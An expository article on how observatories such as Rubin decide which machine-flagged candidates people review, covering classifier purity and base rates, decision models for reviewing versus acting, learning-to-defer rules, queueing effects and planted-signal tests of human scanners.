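# Human review of discoveries flagged by autonomous scientific instruments

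## Machine detections, human reviewers and what is at stake

Many scientific instruments, including survey telescopes, gravitational-wave detectors, planetary rovers and robotic laboratories, now run software that searches each new measurement for anything unusual and flags what it finds. A flagged detection that nobody has yet confirmed is called a candidate. Many candidates turn out to be faults in the data or objects already in the catalogues, so research teams have long had a human reviewer examine the evidence and accept, reject or correct a candidate before they claim a discovery. This work is called review or vetting.

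That arrangement works only if there are few enough candidates for people to review. On 24 February 2026 the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a survey telescope in Chile, sent out its first public alerts, the machine-readable messages that announce candidates to other instruments and to people. The observatory counted 800,000 that night. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer would need nearly 6,700 hours to check them all. Somebody has to decide which few candidates a person sees, and whether that happens before or after the instrument acts. Those decisions depend on how often the software and the reviewer err, how serious each kind of error is, and how long the phenomenon lasts.

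### One candidate from image to announcement

Suppose a star explodes in a distant galaxy while Rubin is photographing that part of the sky. The camera takes a new image roughly every 40 seconds and sends it to a data centre in California, where software subtracts a template built from earlier images of the same patch. Anything that has not changed cancels out. The supernova remains as a dot in the difference image, along with asteroids, flickering stars and many artefacts, such as traces of cosmic rays that struck the detector or residue from slightly misaligned images. In a draft paper on its alert system, Rubin Observatory (2026) estimates that artefacts may outnumber real sources ten to one among the raw detections.

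A real/bogus classifier, software that separates true changes in the sky from artefacts, then scores every detection. Acero-Cuellar, Bianco and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Machine-Learned Reliability Scoring for Image Differencing*, describe Rubin's classifier, a small neural network that takes three 51-pixel-square cutouts (the template, the new image and the difference) and returns a number between 0 for an artefact and 1 for a real source. When the public stream opened, the observatory raised the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.5, and detections that scored lower produced no alert. The rest go out as alerts with up to twelve months of the object's history. Findeisen, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System*, give the delay as 60 to 120 seconds after the shutter closes.

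Seven software services, called brokers, receive the full stream. They compare each alert with catalogues of known objects, estimate what kind of object triggered it, and run filters, which are sets of rules that an alert either passes or fails. Rubin Observatory's guide to brokers gives the simple example of a filter that passes anything brighter than 21st magnitude that is less than six days old and has two earlier detections. The supernova would pass this filter on its third detection.

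*The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) describes how astronomers then "scan" the surviving candidates on a web page, weighing the cutouts, the changes in brightness and any catalogue entry nearby. The astronomers report the good ones to the Transient Name Server, the International Astronomical Union's official register, and ask another telescope for follow-up, often a spectrum that shows what kind of star exploded. Soraisam, Avner and colleagues (2026), in *GOATS*, ran such a process from start to finish with software that links a broker to the Gemini telescopes and others. They picked targets from Rubin's alerts, triggered follow-up within minutes of the detections, and obtained spectra that identified several supernovae of different types.

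In this version of the chain, a person must agree before any telescope turns or any entry reaches the register. At gravitational-wave observatories, people review alerts after the software has sent them. If reviewers reject an alert, they can withdraw it with a public notice called a retraction. In some surveys, no person is involved between detection and claim. Supernova 2023tyk, for example, went from discovery to a publicly posted classification without any human action.

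### From telegrams to machine scores

Astronomers used to announce discoveries in telegrams and circulars written by people. As surveys grew, they moved to messages that a telescope's software could read and act on. The Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey in California that preceded Rubin, went furthest in this direction. It sends out hundreds of thousands of unfiltered detections for brokers to sort.

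Astronomers developed real/bogus classifiers in response to the same pressure. Rubin Observatory cites work by Bailey and colleagues (2007), Bloom and colleagues (2012) and Brink and colleagues (2013). The earlier classifiers were mostly random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and they used measurements that astronomers had chosen. Deep neural networks that learn directly from the pixels have since replaced them. Rehemtulla and colleagues report accuracies above 99% and remark that the problem could be called solved, though each new survey still needs its own training data.

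Human judgment also enters through those training data, where it is easy to overlook. In November 2025 Rubin's staff put 242,391 detections on Zooniverse, a website for volunteer research, and asked the public to label each one real or bogus. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues kept only the high-confidence labels and used 13,178 of them to tune the model that scored the first public alerts. They then tested the model on artificial stars inserted into the images. Its scores were biased on faint sources, which they attribute to the volunteers' labels; even experts tended to mark faint detections as bogus. A later version, also trained on artificial stars, reduced the bias, but the alerts still used the earlier version in April 2026. Later reviewers cannot correct this kind of error because they never see faint sources that score below the cutoff.

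Sources at the observatory differ on how many alerts there will be. Findeisen and colleagues give up to 10,000 per visit (one pointing of the telescope) and 10 million per night, and Rehemtulla and colleagues also use a figure of about ten million. The observatory's February announcement and its page on alert brokers both say up to seven million. These are all forecasts for a survey that started only at the end of June 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026). Actual nights vary a good deal. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) reports that the telescope came back that week from eleven nights of repairs to the camera's cooling system, and that processing of 17 visits yielded 23,301 good detections, or about 1,370 per visit.

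### Ten real events in a million

Four quantities describe how well a chain like this works.

- **Recall** is the share of real events that a classifier or reviewer accepts. Rubin's staff call it completeness.
- **Purity** is the share of accepted candidates that are real.
- **Base rate** is the share of all items examined that are real events of the kind sought.
- **Latency** is the time from the signal's arrival to a given step, such as the alert or the reviewer's verdict.

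A classifier's accuracy can be a thousand times higher than its purity, the share of flagged candidates that are of the kind sought, though the two are easily confused. If 10 of 1,000,000 candidates are of the rare kind sought, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on both rare and other candidates will flag about 10 rare ones and 10,000 others, giving a purity of about 0.1%.

| | Real | False |
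|---|---|---|
| Examined | 10 | 999,990 |
| Passed to the reviewer | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| Rejected | about 0.1 | about 990,000 |

Recall is 99%, but purity is about 0.1%, so the reviewer sees about a thousand false candidates for every real one. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all the candidates takes about 83 hours, or two working weeks for one person. Even if the reviewer worked without stopping, a real event would wait about 42 hours on average for a verdict. This calculation also assumes that someone who has just rejected a thousand candidates will recognise the next real one, and only tests with planted signals can show whether they do.

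The general relation is short. Write r for recall, b for the base rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the share of unwanted candidates that the classifier passes. Then

purity = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, purity depends almost entirely on f. For half of the passed candidates to be correct in this example, f would have to drop from one in a hundred to about one in a hundred thousand. The same classifier reaches 91% purity on the easier job of telling real sources from artefacts, with ten artefacts to each real source. This is why real/bogus sorting can look nearly solved while an astronomer who wants one rare kind of explosion still faces thousands of wrong candidates, most of them real objects of some other kind.

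Rubin's formal requirement for transients is 90% recall and 95% purity at a signal-to-noise ratio of six, averaged over the whole survey. If the full stream had exactly that purity, 350,000 of seven million nightly alerts would be false.

A second classifier can shorten the review, but its benefit is limited because classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same candidates. If it were also right 99% of the time and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would cut the 10,000 false candidates to 100 and the review to under an hour. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026), which applies classifiers to Rubin alerts from eleven nights in July and October, gives an example of a shared mistake. A variable star that Rubin detects several times in one night can look like a slow-moving asteroid, and neither of the two classifiers tested could tell the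 difference. The remedy was to use a different kind of information, the record of what Rubin had already detected at that spot.

The broker Lasair takes a similar approach. *Lasair's r0b*, the documentation for a second real/bogus classifier under development in March 2026, calls Rubin's own score very useful for first cuts but "not sufficient" for a clean stream. The new classifier adds other features from the alert and considers only objects with at least two detections. Requiring a second detection makes the stream cleaner but delays it, since the telescope must first return to the same patch of sky.

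Recall also depends on the whole chain, not only the classifier. Findeisen and colleagues found that during the last part of the camera's commissioning in 2025, the processing system handled 73% of science images, with most of the losses caused by an outdated copy of a database. A classifier with 90% recall on the surviving images would have caught about two thirds of the real events. Human reviewers could not have recovered the missing alerts at the time, however careful they were. The observatory has since dealt with the main causes of the losses.

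### Three decisions with different costs

A flag can lead an observatory to use instrument time, permanently discard data, or tell the public, and a mistake does very different damage in each case.

Lost instrument time is the least serious consequence of a false candidate. The telescope wastes one observation and returns to its queue, but the waste adds up because spectrographs are scarce. Rehemtulla and colleagues expect the number of new transients to grow much faster than the capacity to take their spectra, and they conclude that automated follow-up has to put purity first. The loss is greater when follow-up interrupts a large survey. Rubin can interrupt its own survey to follow up gravitational waves, neutrinos, supernovae in our own galaxy and hazardous asteroids. *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations* (2026) reports that machine-readable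 alerts cut latency significantly compared with manual handling. As of 2 July 2026, there was no machine-readable alert stream for potentially hazardous asteroids.

Recall matters most when an instrument discards data. Particle colliders must do this because they produce far more collisions than anyone could store, and a spacecraft with a slow radio link may have to as well. Keeping a false candidate takes up some storage, but a discarded real event is lost without anyone learning that it occurred, so the records of working systems don't show these failures. Rubin's cutoff of 0.5 has milder consequences. A detection that scores below it produces no alert, but the observatory reprocesses its images for annual data releases, and an astronomer may find the event there. By then a supernova will have faded, leaving a few dots of light in the images and no spectrum.

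Scientists can retract a mistaken announcement, and this often works well enough when the audience is other astronomers, who lose some telescope time. A warning to the general public is harder to take back, since people may already have acted on it, and they may take the next one less seriously. Withholding a warning can also cause harm if the danger is real. For the same candidate, an observatory might therefore sensibly let software point a telescope within minutes, forbid it to delete anything, and require a person's approval before a press release.

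### What makes a discovery high-stakes

The stakes are clearest for public safety. According to the Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, making a 10-year time-lapse*, scientists have found about 40% of near-Earth objects larger than 140 metres, and Rubin should raise that share to 70%. An object that size could devastate a region if it hit Earth. If a reviewer wrongly rejects one, or it waits in a queue for days, people lose time they might need to prepare.

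A discovery can also be high-stakes because it would overturn much accepted science, as a signal from another civilisation would. A false claim is the greater worry here, because other groups drop their own work to check it and the field may spend years arguing about it. Such discoveries also have, almost by definition, a very low base rate, so even a very good detector will produce mostly false detections, as in the ten-in-a-million example.

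Slow review can also lose observations that cannot be repeated. The first light to escape an exploding star is brief, and so is the glow after two neutron stars collide. When astronomers followed up the collision of August 2017, infrared spectra from the Gemini South telescope helped to establish that the merger had made heavy elements. If they had waited for a long review, the glow would have faded before they could take those spectra.

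These reasons favour different arrangements. Possible scientific upheaval is a reason to review a detection more and announce it later, while a fading source is a reason to point the telescope before reviewing the detection. Asteroids can require both speed and careful review. An object found a few days before a possible impact leaves little time for checking, but a false warning could make people leave their homes unnecessarily.

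## When a review is worth the delay

A human check can stop an instrument from acting on a false candidate, but it takes time, and the reviewer can be wrong. A small model shows how these effects trade off. It treats one candidate at a time, puts every gain and loss on a single scale, and assumes that the team knows how often its software and reviewers are right. Few observatories meet any of these conditions, but the model gives a rule to test against harder cases.

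### One candidate and three choices

Suppose software flags a candidate that is real with probability p. Acting on a real event at time t is worth V(t), which falls as the event fades. Acting on a false candidate results in a loss of C, and a review results in a loss of c. The reviewer accepts a share s of real candidates (the reviewer's recall) and rejects a share r of false ones.

Doing nothing is worth zero. If the team acts at once, it gains V(0) when the candidate is real and loses C when it is false, so the average result is

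pV(0) − (1 − p)C.

If the team reviews first, it gains V(t) only from real candidates that the reviewer accepts, loses C only on false ones that the reviewer lets through, and pays c every time:

psV(t) − (1 − p)(1 − r)C − c.

Subtracting the first result from the second shows that review beats acting at once when

r(1 − p)C − c > p[V(0) − sV(t)].

The left side is the money or time saved on false candidates, minus the money or time the review takes. The right side is what is lost on real candidates through delay and the reviewer's mistakes. A candidate can pass this test and still not deserve a review, because reviewing it and following it up without review may both be worse than doing nothing.

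With V(0) = 100, V(t) = 98, C = 20, c = 1, s = 0.95 and r = 0.9, acting at once on a candidate that is 90% likely to be real is worth 88 on average, and reviewing it first is worth 82.6, so the team should act at once. If the candidate is only 10% likely to be real, acting at once loses 8 on average, while reviewing first gains 6.5. Reviewing first is the better choice when the probability is between about 3% and about 68%. Below that range, both options lose on average, so the team should leave the candidate alone.

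In this example, a review loses 6.9 points on each real event, of which 2 come from waiting and 4.9 from real events that the reviewer wrongly rejects. A more accurate reviewer would therefore help more than a faster one. That changes when the event fades quickly, as the glow of a neutron-star merger does.

| Value left after the review | Do nothing below | Review first between | Act at once above |
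|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3% | 3% and 68% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 6% and 24% | 24% |
| 20 | 14% | 14% and 17% | 17% |

Once the delay removes more than about 83% of the value, review is not the best choice at any probability.

When an error would do more harm, review is worth the delay even for candidates that are very likely real. If C is 2,000 instead of 20, as it might be for a public warning, review is the best choice when the probability that a candidate is real is between 69% and 99.6%. Below 69%, too many false candidates would get past this reviewer, so the team needs a second, different check or should stay silent.

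Very rare events are difficult for the same reason. In the earlier example of ten real events in a million, only 0.1% of the candidates the classifier passed were real. With C back at 20, a single review of such a candidate is worthwhile only if a real event is worth more than about 3,200 times the cost of the review. Even then, fewer than 1% of the accepted candidates would be real. Teams looking for very rare events therefore need several checks in a row.

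### Acting first and withdrawing later

A team can also act at once, review in the meantime, and withdraw if the reviewer rejects the candidate. Let D be the damage that remains after the team withdraws a false action. Assume, pessimistically, that withdrawing a real event by mistake loses its whole value. The average result is then

psV(0) − (1 − p)[(1 − r)C + rD] − c.

Acting at once and reviewing afterwards is better than reviewing first when ps[V(0) − V(t)] > (1 − p)rD, that is, when the value saved by not waiting exceeds the damage that a withdrawal cannot undo. It is better than acting with no review when (1 − p)r(C − D) > c + p(1 − s)V(0).

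With D = 2 and the other numbers as before, acting first and withdrawing later is the best policy between about 49% and 72%. Its advantage there is small because a real event loses only 2 points during the review. If the event loses half its value during the review, the same policy is best from about 5% to 72%, and reviewing first is never best. At 10%, for example, acting first and withdrawing later yields 5.1, compared with 2.0 for reviewing first.

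Whether a review is worth the delay depends on D. D is small for a telescope, which can go back to its queue, and larger for a rover, which cannot get back a day spent driving to the wrong rock. When software deletes data, D equals C and the later review is wasted effort. For public warnings, D is somewhere in between.

### Reject rules and deferral rules

The idea of sending only uncertain cases to a person is decades old. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a classifier that may refuse to answer. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of c. With two possible answers, the classifier should refuse whenever the probability of the first answer is between c and 1 − c (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). If c is 0.2, the software decides alone only when that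 probability is above 80% or below 20%.

The model above reduces to this rule if the reviewer is perfect, nothing fades, and V and C both equal 1. The limits of 3% and 68% are lopsided because of unequal stakes, delay and the reviewer's errors. Chow also showed that a team can calculate the error rate from how the share of refused cases changes with the threshold.

Chow's rule requires a penalty for each refusal, while methods for selective prediction use a target instead. They measure a classifier's coverage, the share of cases it decides alone, and its selective risk, the average loss on those cases. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem. A team can set the highest error rate it will accept and maximise coverage, as in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), or it can fix the coverage and minimise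 errors. The second version suits an observatory with a fixed staff. If reviewers can examine 1,000 candidates a night, the cutoffs must send them no more than that.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies selective prediction to software that identifies molecules from their mass spectra. The software abstains when its confidence in an identification is too low. The laboratory can still keep that identification as a lower-confidence candidate for an expert to review, so abstaining does far less harm than deleting it would.

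Neither approach takes account of who receives the difficult cases. Chow's fixed penalty for refusal is equivalent to assuming that the reviewer is equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called the result learning to defer. They trained software to reduce the combined errors of the software and the reviewer, and proved that the older reject rules are the special case where the reviewer's loss is constant. Their example is a program that detects melanoma but does badly on tumours without pigment. An ordinary reject rule sends those tumours to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide despite its low confidence.

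*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the best deferral rule when all errors are equally serious. The software should send a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right about it as the software's own best answer. A classifier that is 70% sure should therefore decide on a candidate itself if the reviewer is right about that kind of candidate 60% of the time, but send it to the reviewer if that figure is 80%.

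The harder problem is to learn this rule from past decisions, since standard training methods cannot directly minimise a count of errors. Mozannar and Sontag's solution adds "defer" to the list of possible answers and trains the network to minimise

−log q(correct answer) − e log q(defer),

where q is the probability that the network gives to each option, and e is 1 if the expert got that training example right and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards deferral only where the expert succeeded. Their main theorem is that minimising this quantity leads to the best rule, provided that the training data and the network's flexibility are unlimited.

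A classifier trained to take account of the reviewer's accuracy can work better than one trained alone and compared with the reviewer afterwards. Mozannar and Sontag show this with a small example in which the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the software can only separate answers with a straight line. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither, while one trained with the expert in mind can specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. A survey with a small neural network on a spacecraft or telescope might gain in the same way, although the published tests of these methods mostly use everyday photographs, chest X-rays and online posts, often with simulated experts.

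For an existing classifier, adjusting two cutoffs may be enough. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) focuses on how to set them in practice. It cites a 2023 proof that finding the best linear classifier and deferral rule together is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

### What a queue does to the rule

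So far the wait has been the same for every candidate. In practice it depends on how many others are waiting. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each candidate can handle 120 an hour. In the simplest queue, with one reviewer, candidates that arrive at random and review times that vary randomly around their average, the mean time from arrival to verdict is

1/(μ − λ),

where μ is the number of reviews that the reviewer can do in an hour and λ is the number of candidates that arrive.

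| Arrivals per hour | Mean time to verdict | Candidates waiting or under review | Total delay from one extra candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 minute | 1 | 2 minutes |
| 114 | 10 minutes | 19 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 119 | 1 hour | 119 | 120 hours |

At 120 arrivals an hour or more, the queue grows without limit. Just below that rate, small changes in arrivals have a large effect on delay. For example, a filter that removes five of 119 candidates an hour cuts the mean time from an hour to ten minutes. The last column gives the total time lost by an extra candidate and everything behind it, μ/(μ − λ)². At 114 arrivals an hour, a candidate spends ten minutes in the queue but delays the others by more than three hours in total. A team that counts only the reviewer's 30 seconds will therefore send far too much to review.

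If an event loses 2% of its remaining value every minute, it is still worth 98 after a one-minute wait, as in the first example, but only about 30 after an hour. The longer wait shrinks the range in which review is the best choice from 3–68% to 10–19%. A busy team should therefore drop some doubtful candidates that it would check on a quiet night, and act on some promising ones without review.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a more general queue, in which people check the output of AI systems and mistakes that escape come back as extra work. The average wait before a review starts is

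[ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(1 + v²)/2] × m,

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up, m is the mean time per case, and v measures how much that time varies (its standard deviation divided by its mean). If every review took exactly 30 seconds, v would be zero and the wait would be half that in the simple queue. A few candidates that each need an hour of argument have the opposite effect, even if the typical one takes seconds.

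In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, acting first and correcting later also takes up reviewers' time, because the same reviewers handle the corrections. If each review takes 30 seconds but one candidate in ten later returns and needs ten minutes to sort out, the average rises to 90 seconds per candidate and a reviewer's capacity drops from 120 candidates an hour to 40. Bartolucci and Vivo assume, rather than measure, that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with review time but levels off above zero, because some errors do not show up however long the reviewer looks.

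A fixed cutoff cannot adjust to these changes in load. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies the same problem with harmful posts on social media platforms. Its rule sends a post to review only if the loss a review would avoid exceeds the delay it would add. The rule estimates that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

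Lykouris and Weng also found that checking a post with a predictable average but a wide range of possible outcomes can be worth more than checking a borderline post with a narrow range. The usual practice of reviewing whatever lies closest to the cutoff is therefore flawed. In science, the equivalent of a wide-range post would be a candidate that is probably dull but could be extraordinary.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculated how the threshold for referring an answer to an expert should change as the queue grows. In their experiments, a language model answers questions and can pass each one to an expert, who has a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a referral, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. With these values and an empty queue, the best rule refers only answers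 with at most about a 69% chance of being right, and this limit drops as the queue grows. Their experts are always right, as are the reviewers in Lykouris and Weng's model, so both models probably overstate the benefit of review.

The number of reviewers on duty can matter as much as the software. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) models a clinic where software moves urgent lung scans to the front of the queue. Adding a fourth radiologist during working hours brought the time saved close to zero. Outside working hours, having one fewer radiologist and a slightly different arrival rate could raise the saving to nearly an hour. Sorting candidates by urgency helps most when reviewers are scarce, so an observatory that tests its ranking software on a quiet night may see no benefit.

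A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. With these figures as values of r in the model above, the reviewer lets through 28% of false candidates instead of 17%, and the lowest probability worth reviewing rises from 4.6% to 6.7%.

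Mou and colleagues' remedy is a deferral rule that tracks the reviewer's recent accuracy and sends the reviewer fewer cases as it drops. The rule outperformed a fixed one in their tests, but those tests used simulated experts. It also requires finding out soon after a review whether the reviewer was right, and an astronomer may wait weeks for the spectrum that confirms this. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models the reviewer's accuracy as a function of the work already done, and sets lower and upper limits on the share of cases sent to the reviewer. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses teams whose members have different strengths. The software has to learn those strengths while keeping each person's long-run workload within bounds.

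### Errors that software and reviewer share

A test on ordinary artefacts can overstate the rejection rate r, because the classifier removes the easy ones before review and passes those that look most like real events. Suppose that a reviewer rejects 90% of the artefacts in the test but only 50% of those in the real queue. Of the 10,000 false candidates in the earlier example, the reviewer would accept 5,000, five times the 1,000 that the team expected.

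This reverses the decision in the first example. At p = 0.1, a review with r = 0.9 gained 6.5, but with r = 0.5 it loses 0.7, so doing nothing is better. Review is now the best choice only when p is between 11% and 53%.

Madras and colleagues' melanoma example shows the same problem with missed cases, because the doctor is weak exactly where the program is weak. Rubin's classifier is similarly biased against faint sources. Experts share this bias, so a reviewer who does see a faint source is likely to reject it too. The relevant recall s is therefore recall on the real events that reach the reviewer, which may be lower than on a general sample.

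A second opinion adds most when it rests on different evidence. Madras and colleagues allow for this by giving the person information that the software lacks, as do Mozannar and Sontag. A reviewer who sees only the same three image cutouts as the classifier can contribute little beyond general experience, but one who also has the object's history, or an image from another telescope, can catch mistakes that the cutouts alone would not reveal.

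### Probabilities and prices that nobody knows

All of these rules depend on p, and software often gets p wrong. If scores are well calibrated, one in ten candidates with a score of 10% is real. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds gave a better balance between errors and refusals on remote-sensing images taken with several sensors.

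A language model's confidence can far exceed its accuracy. Saketos and colleagues tested two models on medical exam questions and measured confidence by how many of 20 answers to the same question agreed. When all 20 agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated these scores as the true probability of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best rule that learned from the experts' verdicts. Treating the scores this way did far less harm on two sets of mathematics problems, where they were more informative.

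Scores are hardest to calibrate for novel events, because there are no past examples to check them against. Scores that are right on average over 10,000 familiar supernovae can still be meaningless for one object of a new kind. If the software gives that object a 1% chance of being real when the true chance is 10%, the team ignores it and misses the 6.5 points that a review would bring. A new instrument fault can cause the opposite mistake. If the software gives the resulting signal a 90% chance of being real when the true chance is 10%, the team acts at once and loses 8 points on average.

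*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to decline to classify a case: ambiguity, when the case could belong to more than one known class, and novelty, when it resembles nothing in the training data. Sending reviewers only the candidates with middling probabilities catches only the ambiguous cases, because a classifier can give a confident score to something it has never encountered. An instrument meant to find new things also needs to send reviewers the candidates that look unfamiliar, whatever their score.

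Deferral can also leave the software's mistakes undetected, because the software receives a reviewer's verdict only on the cases it passes on. If it is overconfident about one kind of candidate, it stops deferring those candidates, and nothing corrects the error. Saketos and colleagues counter this with deliberately pessimistic estimates of the software's accuracy, so more cases go to the expert until enough verdicts have come in. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for one post at a time, chosen because its label would improve later decisions. A survey could do something similar by giving reviewers a small random sample of the candidates it normally discards. Judged by the inequality alone, most of those reviews would be a waste, but only they can show whether the discarded candidates deserved their low scores.

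The values assigned to the outcomes are as uncertain as their probabilities. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) acknowledges that designing a cost function for every problem may not be feasible. For routine supernovae, an astronomer can measure the stakes in hours of telescope time, but nobody has a comparable figure for the first signal from another civilisation, or for the harm to a field that announces one by mistake.

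The team can use the model without knowing absolute values for V, C and c, because only their ratios affect the decision. It can also start from a decision and calculate how much a discovery would have to be worth to justify it. Few people could say what a unique discovery is worth, but many could say whether it is worth more than 3,200 half-minute reviews, or about 27 hours of one person's time.

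A team that chooses a threshold for announcing discoveries implies how it weighs the harm of a false announcement against the value of a true one, even if it refuses to assign numbers to them. Announcing is better than staying silent when pV exceeds (1 − p)C, where p is the probability that the discovery is real, V is the value of a true announcement, and C is the harm of a false one. An observatory that announces only when it is at least 99% sure therefore treats a false announcement as 99 times as bad as a true one is good. At a threshold of 90%, the ratio is 9. Two groups that disagree about when to announce may agree about the evidence and differ only in this ratio.

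## Planted-signal tests of human reviewers in astronomy

Astronomers estimate how many real events a survey's reviewers reject by planting artificial events in real data and counting how many the reviewers accept. The survey's ordinary records cannot show this, because a real event that a reviewer rejected looks just like an artefact in them.

### How the test works

In an imaging survey, a team simulates the light of a supernova, adds it to a real image with all its noise and faults, and runs the usual software on the result. If the software flags the planted supernova, it goes into the reviewer's queue without being labeled as artificial. After the review, the team compares the verdicts with its secret list of planted events and removes those events from the results.

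If n planted events reach the reviewer, who accepts k of them, recall is about s = k/n, with a standard error of

√[s(1 − s)/n].

A reviewer who accepts 475 of 500 planted events has a recall of 95%, give or take one percentage point. Small tests reveal little about rare mistakes, because a reviewer who accepts all 100 planted events in a test could still be missing 3% of real ones.

Planted real events measure only recall, so a reviewer who accepted every candidate would get a perfect score. To measure how well reviewers reject false candidates, a team has to plant some of those too, which is harder because artefacts come from faults that nobody designed.

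The result also applies only to events like those planted. Planting ordinary supernovae shows how often a survey's reviewers catch ordinary supernovae, but very little about how they would treat the first example of something new. People can sometimes recognize something unlike the examples they have seen. *A transient search using combined human and machine classifications* (Wright, Lintott and colleagues, 2017) cites Space Warps, a project in which volunteers looked for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. The volunteers picked out a red lens even though every example they had seen was blue. That is encouraging, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often reviewers would catch something new.

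Reviewers who know that some candidates are artificial may look harder than usual. Planting also makes real-looking events more common, and people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones (the low-prevalence effect). So recall measured with planted events may be too high for a survey that stops planting after the test. A survey that plants events all year largely avoids this problem, because its reviewers always work under test conditions.

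### Supernova scanners against classifiers

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey searched for supernovae for three months a year from 2005 to 2007. About 20 people scanned the candidates, often hundreds or thousands of images a night, and sorted them into ten classes. The team planted about 2,500 artificial supernovae to check the scanners' work. On average, the scanners accepted 95.6 ± 1.0% of them.

Several years later, du Buisson, Sivanandam and colleagues (2015), in *Machine Learning Classification of SDSS Transient Survey Images*, tried six kinds of classifier on 27,480 objects from the survey's last two seasons, including the planted ones. They trained and tuned the classifiers on three quarters of the objects and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of real objects that each classifier accepted. In the last column, an object counts as real if the scanners had labelled it real.

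| | Planted supernovae | 135 supernovae confirmed by spectra | All objects labelled real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scanners | 0.956 | not measured | not measured |
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Neural network | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Minimum error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Support vector machine | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

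The random forest's lead over the scanners in the first column is 1.4 percentage points, too small to show that it performed better. If a quarter of the planted supernovae ended up in the test set, its score is based on about 625 events and has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead is barely more than the combined uncertainty. The classifiers also had the advantage of training on artificial supernovae made by the same method as those in the test.

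The second column suggests that this advantage may matter. The random forest missed 9% of the supernovae that astronomers had confirmed with spectra, three times its rate on planted ones, and did worse than three simpler or older methods. A spectrum shows what an object is without relying on anyone's judgment of an image, so the confirmed supernovae provide another independent test. However, they can't be used to measure what the scanners missed, as the planted events can, because astronomers chose their targets for spectra from candidates that the scanners had already accepted.

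The study also does not show whether people or software were better at rejecting artefacts. The random forest could reach 96% recall on the whole test set, but up to 18% of artefacts would then get through. The team had planted no artefacts, so there is no comparable figure for the scanners. The human recall figure comes from a private communication and is an average, so it hides any differences between scanners or over the course of a shift. Du Buisson and colleagues regard variation within a single scanner as a basic weakness of scanning by eye, because a scanner's standards shift with mood and tiredness in ways that nobody can fully characterise.

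The Dark Energy Survey, which searched for supernovae from Chile, used planted supernovae to decide how much candidate scanning to shift from people to software. Goldstein and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Transient Identification in the Dark Energy Survey*, reprocessed the first season with a random forest that scored detections before anyone saw them. This cut the number of candidates people had to scan by a factor of 13.4. The software lost only 1.0% of the planted supernovae, and most of those it lost were very faint.

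In terms of the earlier model, the survey lost one real event in a hundred to save more than 90% of its reviewers' time. That is a very good trade-off for ordinary supernovae. However, the 1.0% loss was measured only on artificial Type Ia supernovae, a well-understood kind that cosmologists use to measure distances. The planted events had also supplied training examples for the classifier, as in the Sloan comparison.

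### A search in which most of the good candidates are fake

Small icy bodies beyond Neptune are too faint to photograph, but occasionally one passes in front of a star, an event called an occultation, and dims it for about a tenth of a second. *A reduction procedure and pipeline for the detection of trans-Neptunian objects* (Nir, Ofek and Zackay, 2023) describes a search for these occultations with a 55-centimetre telescope that records up to 25 images a second. Software compares each star's brightness over time with hundreds of simulated dips, and a person reviews anything that matches well enough.

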